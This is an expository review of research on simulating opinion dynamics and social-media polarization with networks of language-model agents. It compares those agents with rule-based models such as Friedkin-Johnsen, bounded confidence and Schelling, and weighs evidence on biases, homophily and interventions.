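Fay and Gus illustrate the opposite case. Suppose half of a population trusts officials as much as Fay does and half as little as Gus does. After one notice, the average probability that the vaccine is safe rises only from 50% to 53%. A rule that gave everyone this average response would predict near-perfect agreement, whereas the two halves are moving toward 90% and 20%. The detail matters here because the difference in trust lasts and always moves the same people in the same direction. If each person's reading instead varied from notice to notice, many of the differences would cancel out, and an average might be good enough.

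A rule that leaves out trust could therefore give the wrong prediction, for half of a platform's users, about whether removing false videos would reassure them. Adding the source of each message and people's trust in that source might be enough to fix this, without agents that can hold a conversation.

### From rules to language models

Larooij and Törnberg write that language-model agents "address these limitations" by making interactions more conversational and sensitive to context. Such agents do remove one restriction, since they can bring up things the modeller did not list, such as a national grant or a faulty filter. But rules representing reasoning badly does not show that a language model represents it as people do, and both could be wrong in different ways.

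Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge this gap in their review. They write that language-model agents appear more realistic than agents that follow simple rules, but that it "remains to be demonstrated" that their behaviour matches that of real people. They also cite studies in which language models exaggerated group stereotypes when told to play particular kinds of people. An agent with Gus's persona might therefore distrust every official statement, including ones that people like Gus accept.

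Each part of the objection suggests a different comparison with people:

- **Reasoning.** Researchers could replace a strong argument with a weak one for the same side and see whether people and agents lose confidence in it to the same degree.
- **Interpretation.** They could show the same notice to people who have the same opinion but different levels of trust, then repeat this with agents whose personas match those people.
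- **Dialogue.** They could let some participants ask questions while others read the same information as a plain text. If the conversation changed the agents' opinions more than the people's, the agents would be less accurate for being more conversational.

Researchers could also include a Bayesian or coherence-based rule in the first two comparisons, and it might predict people's responses better than a language model does. It would also be easier to correct, because if Gus's response turned out to be wrong, a modeller could trace the error to the 20% trust in officials or to the assumed chances of removal. Larooij and Törnberg note that it is virtually impossible to determine why a given input to a language model led to a given output. The agent can write an explanation when asked, but researchers would still have to test whether the reasons it gave influenced the answer.

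## 2021 to 2026: networks of language-model agents that argue with each other

Agents that follow simple rules can only use arguments that the modeller has listed. In *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, Betz (2021) removed this limit by building agents around GPT-2, an early language model, and having them debate in English whether drugs should be legalized.

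Each of the 20 agents remembered about eight short posts, which Betz first drew from 660 posts on a debating website. The agents had no stored opinion. Betz instead calculated one from how probable GPT-2 rated claims for and against legalization when they followed the posts an agent remembered. The calculation uses perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable:

opinion = perplexity of claims against / (perplexity of claims for + perplexity of claims against)

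If the average perplexity is 10 for claims supporting legalization and 15 for claims opposing it, the opinion is 15 / (10 + 15) = 0.6, a slight lean towards legalization.

In some runs, agents only forgot posts and adopted posts from each other. When they adopted posts at random, about 6% of agents belonged to a cluster of similar opinions after 150 steps. When they preferred posts from agents with similar opinions, more than 70% belonged to one, and many debates ended in either consensus or two camps. These results agree with Mäs and Flache's argument-exchange model, which Betz set out to rebuild in English.

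Once each agent also had a one-in-five chance of writing a new post at each step, the way agents wrote mattered more than whose posts they adopted. More than 70% of debates reached full consensus when Betz restricted GPT-2 to the most probable next words, compared with fewer than 2% when GPT-2 could also choose improbable ones.

One agent began firmly in favour of legalization, at 0.8, but later wrote a post predicting that it would lead to violent crime. The agent remembered this post, adopted other posts against legalization, and moved from 0.64 to 0.49 in two steps. Agents in Mäs and Flache's model cannot change their own opinions this way, because they never generate new arguments.

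Part of the consensus may come from Betz's prompt, in which every agent declared "I more or less agree with what my peers are saying here" before adding a thought. This statement, combined with a restriction to probable words, could make agents more likely to repeat each other.

### One round of a current model

Later language models can follow instructions, so modellers can simply ask an agent what it thinks. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, used a design that others have since varied. One round works as follows:

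1. Each agent has a persona that includes a starting opinion. One of them is Aisha Patel, a 41-year-old pediatrician who leans Republican and is neutral on the topic.
2. Each agent also has a memory, which begins with the persona and adds a record of every message the agent writes or reads. In another version, the agent keeps a short summary and revises it after each message.
3. The program picks two agents at random.
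4. One of them writes a tweet about the topic.
5. The other reads the tweet and describes its own opinion in words.
6. A second language model converts that description to a number from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive).

The language model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to include the agent's persona and memory in every prompt. Agents read each other's words, and researchers classify those words as numbers only for their own analysis. Some modellers fix who can meet whom, while others let agents choose their partners. Some also ask agents to select an opinion from a list instead of classifying what they write.

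### Agents that drift towards the facts

Chuang and colleagues ran ten GPT-3.5 agents for 100 rounds on each of 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. They presented each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one. Opinions started evenly spread from −2 to +2, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The table shows the results for agents that kept a full record of their messages.

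| Claim | Instruction to show confirmation bias | Average final opinion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, the agents' opinions converged and became more accurate, whatever their personas. They rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones, perhaps because developers had trained the model more thoroughly to refute falsehoods.

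Much of this movement did not depend on discussion, since agents that repeatedly stated their opinion without meeting anyone also tended to move towards the facts. In another test, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, and they ended at an average of −1.3. No averaging rule could have produced this result, because no agent rejected the claim at the start, so the rejection came from the language model.

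The strong instruction was to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". Agents' final opinions were much more varied, which Chuang and colleagues describe as fragmentation in line with earlier opinion models. But standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.52 are not far from the starting value of 1.49, so the instruction mostly preserved existing disagreement. Only agents that kept a summary and discussed true claims ended clearly above the starting value, at 1.65. The instruction also closely resembles a decision rule written in English, since agents that obey it can be influenced only by messages that support their own side.

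### Fixed networks and similar neighbours

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed 50 agents in a fixed network. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini and had a randomly assigned age, gender, education level and set of personality traits. On each simulated day, an agent read those of its neighbours' opinions that were within 2 points of its own on a scale from −2 to +2. It added a summary of them to its long-term memory, then stated a new opinion in words and as a number.

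The researchers ran the same test with the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and with bounded confidence, using three kinds of network: a small-world network, which has tight clusters joined by a few shortcuts; a scale-free network, in which a few agents have very many ties; and a random network. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the simulation from separate parts that they could change one at a time. The table shows how much the variance of opinion changed in each case.

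| Network | Friedkin-Johnsen | Bounded confidence | Wang and colleagues' agents | Sarangi and colleagues' reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | −0.240 | −0.219 | +0.584 | +0.520 |
| Scale-free | −0.227 | +0.238 | +0.584 | +0.590 |
| Random | −0.221 | +0.002 | +0.936 | +0.460 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two numerical rules reproduce polarization poorly and that language-model agents simulate it more accurately. But both rules only average opinions, so neither can move anyone outside the starting range. Repulsion, argument exchange and Baumann and colleagues' reinforcement rule would have made a stronger comparison, because modellers designed them to explain how moderates become extreme. The researchers had no data on how people would have responded in the same network. They treat the rise in polarization as confirmation that the simulation is accurate, because earlier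 research had found polarization alongside echo chambers.

The reproduction matched the original best in the scale-free network. Variance rose by 0.590, and the correlation between agents' opinions and their neighbours' rose by 0.579, compared with 0.670 in the original. Disagreement between neighbours fell in both studies. But the correlation had started at about −0.20, so it ended at only 0.38, a moderate level of agreement. In the small-world network, disagreement between neighbours fell in Wang and colleagues' study but rose slightly in Sarangi and colleagues' study.

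The reproduction also made it possible to test whether hearing from similar neighbours caused the polarization. In the scale-free network, opinion variance started at about 2.13.

| Neighbours that agents heard from | Final variance | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Those with similar opinions | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random ones | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Those with distant or opposing opinions | 1.80 | 0.41 |

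Agents became less polarized when they heard from opponents, the opposite of what repulsion would predict. Wang and colleagues had found a similar effect when they showed opposing views to agents with extreme opinions. A general reminder that issues are rarely black and white also reduced polarization. The correlation between neighbours' opinions was about as high when agents heard from random or opposing neighbours as when they heard from like-minded ones, so the filter did not cause the agreement.

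Sarangi and colleagues next let agents post, reply and like. When they removed the agents' record of their own past decisions, the final variance fell from 2.99 to 2.70 and opinions became less stable. Part of the polarization therefore came from agents sticking to what they had already said.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B gave a final variance of 2.61 but a correlation with neighbours of −0.11. The Qwen agents became more extreme without coming to agree with their neighbours. Their personas or the model's own tendencies may have influenced them more than their neighbours did.

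### A thousand agents that choose their contacts

In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents decided whom to keep talking to. In each simulation, 1,000 agents discussed one issue: support for the Republican or Democratic Party, gun control, or a ban on abortion. Each agent's persona consisted only of a starting opinion and an instruction to be someone who cares about the issue. The starting opinions roughly followed a bell curve, with 40% of agents neutral.

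*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, includes the full prompts. In each round, an agent sees a contact's opinion and reasons and says whether it would enjoy continuing to share its thoughts with that person. If it says no, the program assigns it a random new partner. The agent then writes about 50 words to persuade its partner. After reading the messages it received, it selects one of five positions, from left to right, and gives its reasons. The position and reasons become part of its prompt in the next round.

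Most agents soon took sides. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party support, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. The share of contacts between agents in the same camp more than doubled on every issue, reaching between 48.5% and 88.3%.

The split depended on agents choosing their own contacts. When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' network with a random or static one, a single camp dominated. In Baumann and colleagues' model, the whole population also ends up on the same side unless people prefer contacts similar to themselves. Piao and colleagues relate their results to argument exchange, because agents that became more extreme had accumulated more reasons for their side.

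Nobody had told the agents to prefer similar partners. However, Chang and colleagues, whom Piao and colleagues cite, found that language models overestimate political homophily when they generate social networks. If these agents did the same, they may have separated more sharply than people would.

Piao and colleagues also found that agents became more extreme after contact with more extreme members of their own camp, and they compare this to the effect of echo chambers. Any averaging rule would predict this, because the agents moved towards the opinions they heard. Contact with the opposing camp sometimes made agents more extreme too, which fits repulsion better than averaging.

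The wording of the prompts may have discouraged neutrality. On party support, the neutral position is "do not have a tendency", and the prompt for revising an opinion asks whether the agent has "been persuaded to decide your tendency". A neutral agent could take this as a request to choose a side. But neutral opinions survived best on this issue, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

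### Why the agents leaned left

On all three issues, the left-leaning camp ended up larger. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same opinion and had one write a persuasive message to the other. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left after reading a message that supported their own side, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right.

The agents also contradicted their assigned opinions. One supposedly neutral agent, for example, wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Right-leaning agents did this 6.8 percentage points more often than left-leaning ones.

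Even a small one-way drift can have a large effect over many rounds. If 3% of the remaining right-leaning agents switched sides each round and none came back, about a third of the original group would still lean right after 35 rounds.

Piao and colleagues responded by having agents check their own answers. Each agent had to confirm that its message expressed its assigned opinion and that any new opinion was plausible given what it had read. If an agent failed the check, it tried again, and after too many failures it stayed inactive for that step. The check reduced inconsistency by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue. The population still split into two camps, but the camps were now balanced.

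Piao and colleagues conclude that interaction caused the polarization, not the model's inherent bias. Their experiment shows that the population can split without a strong drift to the left, but other tendencies of the model may contribute, such as favouring similar partners or preferring to take a side. The check may also make agents more stubborn, because they are told that others have persuaded them to change their position and are asked to reconsider.

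### Attempts to undo the split

Piao and colleagues then tested five ways to reduce polarization among agents that had already split over party support. They applied each one after round 35 and ran the simulation to round 40. They measured polarization as the agents' average distance from neutral, which ranges from 0 to 2 and was about 1.3 in the unchanged population.

| Change | Fall in average distance from neutral |
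|---|---|
| Agents meet random partners | 0.04 |
| Agents receive messages only from moderate opponents | 0.02 |
| Prompts encourage agents to talk to people with diverse opinions | 0.01 |
| Prompts tell agents to be open to persuasion | 0.15 |
| Influential accounts send everyone neutral messages | 0.11 |

The fourth and fifth changes reduced the measure by 11.8% and 8.8%. Piao and colleagues conclude that promoting openness and access to diverse opinions works better than changing the network. But the most effective change was a direct instruction to be open-minded. Its success may show little more than that agents follow instructions, and a platform cannot change its human users' minds by rewriting a prompt.

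The measure may also understate the benefit of changing the network, because it records how extreme agents' views are, not whether agents disagree. If pairing agents at random led them all to the same extreme view, the division would disappear but the score would rise.

The statistical tests only weakly support the ranking. They compare six successive rounds with and without each change and treat the rounds as independent, even though each round starts from the opinions left by the last. Significant differences in these tests do not show that the ranking would be the same if the researchers ran the whole simulation again.

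The main figures are the same in the preprint and the journal article. In a separate experiment with 100 agents, neutral influencers reduced polarization by 28.2% according to the preprint and 28.5% according to the journal article.

The interpretation changed more. Piao and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the strategies "can be readily transferred to human communication". In the journal article, they call the results hypothesis-generating and no longer describe the polarization as human-like in the title.

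### Why some groups agree and others split

The three main studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why their agents behaved differently.

| | Chuang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Piao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10, using GPT-3.5 | 50, using GPT-4o-mini | 1,000, using GPT-3.5 |
| Topics | Claims with a known answer | A topic chosen to allow different views | Divisive political issues |
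| Starting opinions | Evenly spread | Evenly spread | Mostly neutral or moderate |
| Partners | Random | Fixed neighbours with similar opinions | Chosen by the agents |
| How opinions become numbers | A second model classifies the agent's words | The agent gives a number | The agent selects one of five positions |
| Result | Movement towards the facts | More extreme opinions and more similar neighbours | Two camps |

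The choice of model cannot fully explain the different results, since Chuang and colleagues and Piao and colleagues both used GPT-3.5. Partner choice is a better-supported explanation. Chuang and colleagues paired agents at random, and the agents' opinions moved closer together. Piao and colleagues' agents also ended up mostly on one side when they could not choose their contacts. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* had already shown in 2024 that language-model agents can become polarized in echo chambers.

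In Sarangi and colleagues' reproduction, polarization rose even when agents heard from random neighbours, so partner choice does not explain everything either. Those agents had varied personalities and remembered their own earlier decisions, both of which could help preserve differences.

When a question has a known answer, that answer can pull all agents in the same direction, as it did when Chuang and colleagues' agents started out believing that global warming was a hoax. On political issues, the model may pull agents less strongly or, as in the drift to the left, for a different reason. But a known answer may not always prevent a split, since Piao and colleagues report that additional experiments on the flat Earth theory supported their main findings.

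Prompts also differ in what they ask agents to decide. Piao and colleagues' agents read all the messages they have received and then choose a position. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), one agent defends a position and the other must say whether it accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a series of debates in which an imbalance between accepting and rejecting arguments led agents towards agreement. Those agents had no distinct personalities and no social network, either of which might have slowed the move towards agreement.

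The choice of polarization measure can hide a real difference between results or make similar results look opposed. On false claims, Chuang and colleagues' agents ended with an average opinion of −1.33, so their average distance from neutral must have been at least 1.33. Piao and colleagues' two camps scored about 1.3 on the same measure. On this measure, a group that mostly agrees a claim is false is at least as polarized as a population divided between two political parties. The standard deviation would distinguish the two, because it is low when agents agree, even on an extreme opinion.

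Results from one model or group size may not carry over to another. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that agents' answers stayed within the range of their starting opinions in some model families but not in others. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its original preferences. They also found that these effects do not change in a simple way as groups grow. A group of ten agents could therefore reach a different outcome from a group of a thousand, even with the same model and prompts.

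## 2023 to 2026: simulated platforms with language-model users

The agents in the previous section mostly exchanged messages with a partner or a few neighbours. Social media users also scroll through a feed, repost posts from it and choose whom to follow. Starting in 2023, researchers built small working platforms on which language models play all the users, so that they could change the feed and observe the effect.

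Petter Törnberg, Diliara Valeeva and colleagues built an early simulated platform with language-model users in 2023. Their agents had personas based on the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of US voters, and used one of three feeds. The first showed popular posts from accounts the user followed, and the second showed popular posts from the whole platform. The third was a "bridging" feed, which showed posts that were popular among users with opposing views. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bridging feed produced more interaction between users of different parties and less toxic language than the other two.

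### A platform with 500 users

In 2025, Larooij and Törnberg asked whether a platform that did very little would still develop the familiar problems of social media. They took 500 personas from the same survey, each with a respondent's age, gender, income, education, religion, party, ideology and interests. A language model added an occupation and hobbies and turned the result into a biography, which also served as the user's public profile.

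Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and GPT-4o-mini made the users' choices. At each step, the program picked a random user, who could do one of the following:

- **Post.** The user saw ten random headlines from a collection of 210,000 news items and wrote a post about one of them.
- **Repost.** The user chose a post from a timeline of ten. Five came from accounts the user followed, and five were widely reposted posts from other accounts.
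- **Follow.** The user decided whether to follow another account, with its biography and follower count in view.

Because the personas stayed the same throughout, the model can show who ends up hearing from whom, but not whether anyone's opinions become more extreme.

The E-I index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of ties crossed party lines. If ties were random and the two parties were the same size, half would.

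Attention was very unequal too. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income:

Gini = average difference between two random users / (2 × average per user)

The Gini coefficient for followers is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one user in a large population has them all. It averaged 0.83. Since users had 6.9 followers on average, this means that two randomly chosen users differed by about 11 followers on average. The most popular user had about 203 followers, and the top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. The Gini coefficient for reposts was 0.94, and most posts received none.

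The third pattern was much weaker. Users with stronger partisan identities had slightly more followers, but the average correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one run the correlation was 0.01. Larooij and Törnberg call this pattern a "social media prism", the sociologist Chris Bail's term for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is. They acknowledge that the correlation is weak but still list the prism among the problems their platform reproduced.

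### Six attempts to fix it

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, again with five runs each.

| Change | Main effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in order of time | Much more equal attention | Partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Somewhat more equal attention | No effect on partisan separation |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Users still mostly engaged with their own side |
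| Favour posts that score highly for reasoning and empathy | More ties between parties and a smaller advantage for partisan users | Slightly less equal attention |
| Hide follower and repost counts | More reposting and following | Little change in the network |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly less equal attention |

The chronological feed had the largest effect. It cut the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, because popular posts no longer got extra visibility. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that partisan users benefited because extreme posts stand out more in an unfiltered feed, but they did not test this.

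Favouring reasoning and empathy increased ties between the parties the most. It raised the average E-I index to −0.74, meaning that about 13% of ties crossed party lines instead of 8%. But one of the five runs on the unchanged platform also scored −0.74, so an improvement of this size can arise by chance.

Larooij and Törnberg treat these effects as upper limits because they made each change stronger than a commercial platform plausibly would. However, the four changes to the feed affected only the five posts from unfollowed accounts. A platform that reordered the whole timeline might see larger effects.

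### Is the platform's structure to blame?

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that problems such as partisan separation and unequal attention may stem from the basic structure of social media. Users discover new accounts through reposts and follow some of them, and the accounts they follow determine what they see and repost next. They argue that this loop can produce both problems "in the absence of recommendation algorithms".

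Their basic platform did have a simple recommendation algorithm, which filled half of each timeline with posts selected for popularity. The chronological feed removed that selection and attention became much more equal, so popularity ranking had caused much of the inequality. Partisan separation did not fall, which supports the claim that echo chambers can form without such ranking.

But reposting and following cannot separate the parties unless users prefer their own side. If users ignored politics, ties would cross party lines about as often as expected by chance. On this platform, the preference came from the language model, which was given each user's party and had access to other users' biographies. The model may have learned from its training data that Democrats follow Democrats and Republicans follow Republicans. This is a serious possibility because Chang and colleagues found that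 language models overestimate political homophily.

Hiding the biographies changed little, but this is a weak test of the explanation. Users still knew their own party, and could often have guessed an author's side because the posts came from agents with partisan personas. A better test would attach random party labels to accounts and see whether users responded to the labels or to the content of the posts. Another would remove party and ideology from the personas.

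Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 produced the same general patterns as GPT-4o-mini, so the result does not depend on a quirk of one model. All three could still exaggerate partisan behavior in the same way.

### Would a simple rule give the same result?

Larooij and Törnberg say that the loop between reposting and following would have been hard to capture without language models. Yet a rule with a single number can match the partisan separation. Suppose two parties are equal in size, and users see equal numbers of posts from each. If users are 3.4 times as likely to repost someone from their own party as someone from the other, and then 3.4 times as likely to follow that person, there will be about 11.5 ties within parties for each tie between them. About 8% of ties then cross party lines, as on the simulated platform.

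The loop reduces the preference needed to keep the share of cross-party ties at 8%. Once 92% of the accounts a user follows belong to their own party, a timeline with half its posts from followed accounts and half from an even mix of both parties contains 71% own-party posts. A preference of about 2.2 at each stage is then enough.

Preferential attachment, a well-known rule, also produces unequal attention because accounts that already have many followers gain new ones faster. Larooij and Törnberg compare their result to it. Sasahara and colleagues' model had already combined reposting with changing ties. Language models could still add something if their choices matched real networks more closely than a rule's do.

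Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, tested this with three sets of real posts: tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tweets about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. They simulated about 1,000 active users from each set. Five language models were used in turn to play the users, reading their past posts, writing new ones, and sometimes replacing one contact with another. For comparison, the researchers ran a numerical rule based on Sasahara and colleagues' model.

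The language models usually came closer than the rule to matching the real networks. On vaccines, their average error in modularity, a measure of how strongly a network divides into communities, was 0.026 to 0.029, compared with 0.064 for the rule. But on Bluesky, the rule better reproduced how often users connected with others who shared their opinion. Gu and colleagues found that a different rate of contact replacement worked best for each network, so the match depended partly on this rate, which the language models did not set.

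Individual changes were much harder to predict. Among users who actually changed their stance, the language models predicted the new stance correctly 34% to 46% of the time, the rule 34% to 41%, and random changes about 33%.

When Gu and colleagues gave the models identical prompts, two models chose the same contact to drop and the same one to add only about 30% of the time. Similar networks can therefore result from different individual choices, so the agreement between Larooij and Törnberg's three models is weaker evidence of how people choose.

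### Platforms checked against real users

Larooij and Törnberg aimed to reproduce general patterns. Composta and colleagues attempted the harder task of reproducing the behaviour of a particular population, using Twitter data from the 2022 Italian election. They gave each of 100 agents a political coalition, an activity level and a typical level of toxicity based on real users. The agents spent 21 simulated days discussing immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and a state income for poor people. The researchers varied the language model, the feed and the starting network, and ran each combination ten times.

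They first compared how often members of each coalition replied to their own side. In one set of runs with a small Llama model, the typical correlation with the real data was 0.85 when the feed favoured followed accounts and popular posts, and 0.6 when it was random. But each correlation compares only four pairs of numbers, one for each coalition, so it would have to reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91% did not. Replies between coalitions matched the real data less well, and 97% to 98% of the correlations for toxicity were not significant.

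Composta and colleagues attribute the poor match partly to the short simulation, in which agents rarely unfollowed anyone. They consider such simulations far from ready to predict real interactions. Their results also show that a general tendency, such as replying to one's own side, is much easier to reproduce than the differences between four real groups.

The researchers also ran the Friedkin-Johnsen rule on the network that the agents formed. Opinions tended to drift towards neutral both under the rule and among the agents, but the agents' opinions moved in sudden jumps. On civil rights, one centrist coalition jumped to full approval while the others did not change, whereas the rule predicted that several coalitions would gradually become more neutral.

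Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested how adding news posts to a feed affects what agents engage with. Their 13,835 agents read random feeds of 40 real tweets. In the unmodified feed, 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows involved news. Adding two news posts raised this to 7.6%, and moving those two posts to the top raised it to 40.8%.

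Li and colleagues found that the amount of news added to feeds had an effect similar in direction and size to that in an earlier experiment with people. But the earlier experiment measured how much news people watched, and the comparison did not cover the much larger effect of moving posts to the top. The agents received all 40 posts in a single prompt, so the order may affect them differently from people who get bored and stop scrolling. Whom the agents followed did not affect their later feeds, so the study does not test Larooij and Törnberg's loop.

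### Chirper.ai, a live network of language models

Chirper.ai is a public platform on which language models run all the accounts. It opened in April 2023 and, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), soon had more than 45,000 accounts. A person writes a short description of an agent's identity and interests but cannot control what it does next. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the platform uses many different models and gives agents summaries of their past encounters.

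*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares Chirper.ai with Mastodon, a network of human users, on features such as post length, emojis and abusive behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026), which covers 32,000 agents and seven million posts, provides the more useful comparison for political separation.

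Hashemi and Macy found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents with similar posts as to follow random agents. Connected agents also became more alike over the following year, including those that had started without any description. This may reflect social influence, but it could also be that all the agents drifted towards the same style. Their posts became easier for a detection tool to recognize as AI-written, and in 2023 the platform's developers were planning to replace its language model.

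On one important measure, assortativity, Chirper.ai was less politically separated (0.13) than the human network that Hashemi and Macy used for comparison (0.58). Assortativity is 0 when ties within groups are no more common than the groups' sizes would produce by chance, and 1 when every tie stays within a group. Larooij and Törnberg's platform was probably more separated than either, since its E-I index of −0.84 corresponds to an assortativity of 0.84 if the two parties are equal. Other measures gave mixed results, and one showed more polarization on Chirper.ai than among people.

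A network of language models therefore doesn't have to split as sharply as Larooij and Törnberg's did. Chirper.ai may have split less because people who create agents there need not give them a party, and only about 1% of the posts had an identifiable political position. This would suggest that the partisan personas in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation mattered a great deal. But Hashemi and Macy don't list reposting among the actions on Chirper.ai, so the weaker separation could also mean that the loop between reposting and following is as important as Larooij and Törnberg think.

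### Combining rules and language

Each run of Larooij and Törnberg's 500-user simulation took several hours. Using language models only for the most influential accounts can save computing time. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) describe two such designs in *Agent-based Modeling*. In HiSim, language models simulate the core users, while ordinary users follow bounded confidence or a similar rule. FDE-LLM uses language models for opinion leaders and equations for everyone else, with data from the Chinese platform Weibo.

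This division suits a platform where a few accounts receive most of the attention. Its weakness is that ordinary users respond only to the number assigned to a leader's post, not to the post's arguments.

Jiang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of agent to compare them. They simulated 50 agents with starting opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control or abortion. Some agents followed the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The others were language models that read their contacts' messages and replied in words. A separate model converted each reply to a number from −1 to +1. After each round, every agent connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own starting opinion.

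The connection rule created like-minded clusters in every mixture of rule-based and language-model agents. The clusters were stronger with rule-based agents, and the variance of opinion was about 0.60 when all agents were rule-based but 0.30 when all used language models. The language-model agents moved further from their starting opinions, so they ended up closer to the middle.

Jiang and colleagues also scored each population with a penalty that rises when agents disagree with their contacts or move away from their own starting opinions. The rule-based population's penalty was 1.14 times the lowest possible on its network, and the language population's was 5.56 times the lowest possible. But the rule-based population had a built-in advantage, because its rule minimizes each agent's share of this penalty. Nobody has shown that people try to minimize the same penalty.

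Language models can also help write the rules. *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026) proposes a method in which a researcher describes the situation, and a language model suggests variables and a decision rule and turns them into code. The researcher can change any of this before running the simulation, which needs no language model.

When they described Schelling's housing problem, the language model proposed this rule:

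score = α × (share of like neighbours) + (1 − α) × (share of empty neighbouring squares)

An agent moves if its score is below its preference for living among similar people. The simulation produced segregated clusters, and Tang and Törnberg say the rule closely mirrors Schelling's, but the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose α is 0.5, the preference is 0.3, and an agent has three unlike neighbours and five empty squares around it. Its score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5/8 = 0.31, so it stays, although none of its neighbours are like it. Under Schelling's rule, an agent that wanted at least 30% of its neighbours to be like it would move. Because the rule is explicit, a researcher can find and remove this difference.

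Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced Schelling's model from its training data, so they also tested it on the "spiral of silence", in which people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. The language model produced a rule in which agents compare the support they perceive with their fear of isolation and lose confidence when support is too low. In the simulation, about 80% of the human users in the minority fell silent, and making minority opinions more visible closed the gap with the majority. But researchers had already published simulations of the spiral of silence, so parts of this rule could also have come from the training data.

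## Do language-model agents behave like people or like simple rules?

Researchers can test whether language-model agents behave like a simple rule by recording the agents' discussions and fitting the rule's equation to them. If the equation also predicts new discussions, the agents are behaving like the rule, whatever reasons they give in their messages. Testing whether they behave like people is harder because it requires records of people in comparable discussions.

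### A shared pull on every agent

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) fitted several equations to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines or gun control. All the agents in a discussion used the same small language model, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 family. Each agent started with one of five stances, from complete opposition to strong agreement, and read posts only from its contacts in a random network. Before every post, it received a reminder of its stance, up to ten of its contacts' posts and its own recent reasoning. Another program converted each post to a number by comparing it with one text that supported the statement under discussion and one that rejected it.

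The most important equation was

next opinion = s × (own current opinion) + n × (contacts' average opinion) + f × (own first opinion) + p × b

The weights s, n, f and p add up to 1. Without the last term, the equation is a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The last term pulls every agent towards the same opinion, b, which depends on the language model and the topic but not on the agents' opinions. Some versions of the equation also gave more weight to contacts with similar opinions, a form of homophily.

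For each combination of language model and topic, the researchers estimated the weights from 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. Including the shared pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Including agents' first opinions barely improved the predictions, even though the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their stance, and including homophily improved them only slightly.

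The weights for Llama agents discussing whether humans cause climate change show how strong the pull can be. Suppose an agent started at −0.5, is still there, and hears only from contacts also at −0.5.

| Influence | Weight | Opinion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own current opinion | 0.653 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Contacts' average opinion | 0.018 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Own first opinion | 0.020 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
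| Shared pull | 0.309 | +0.675 | +0.21 |
| Next opinion | | | −0.14 |

The agent moves most of the way to neutral, although everyone it heard from agreed with it. If all its contacts had been at +0.5 instead, it would have moved to −0.12, almost the same place. If all 30 agents start at −0.5, the equation moves them past neutral in the second round and eventually to about +0.60. None of them would ever move under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. In Chuang and colleagues' simulations, agents who all started out believing global warming was a hoax similarly came to reject the idea.

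The shared pull had a larger weight than the contacts in all nine combinations of model and topic, although the two were nearly equal for Gemma agents discussing gun control. On most topics, contacts had less influence on the Llama agents than on the Qwen and Gemma agents. On vaccines, an equation that ignored the Llama agents' contacts predicted their average opinion slightly better than the full equation did.

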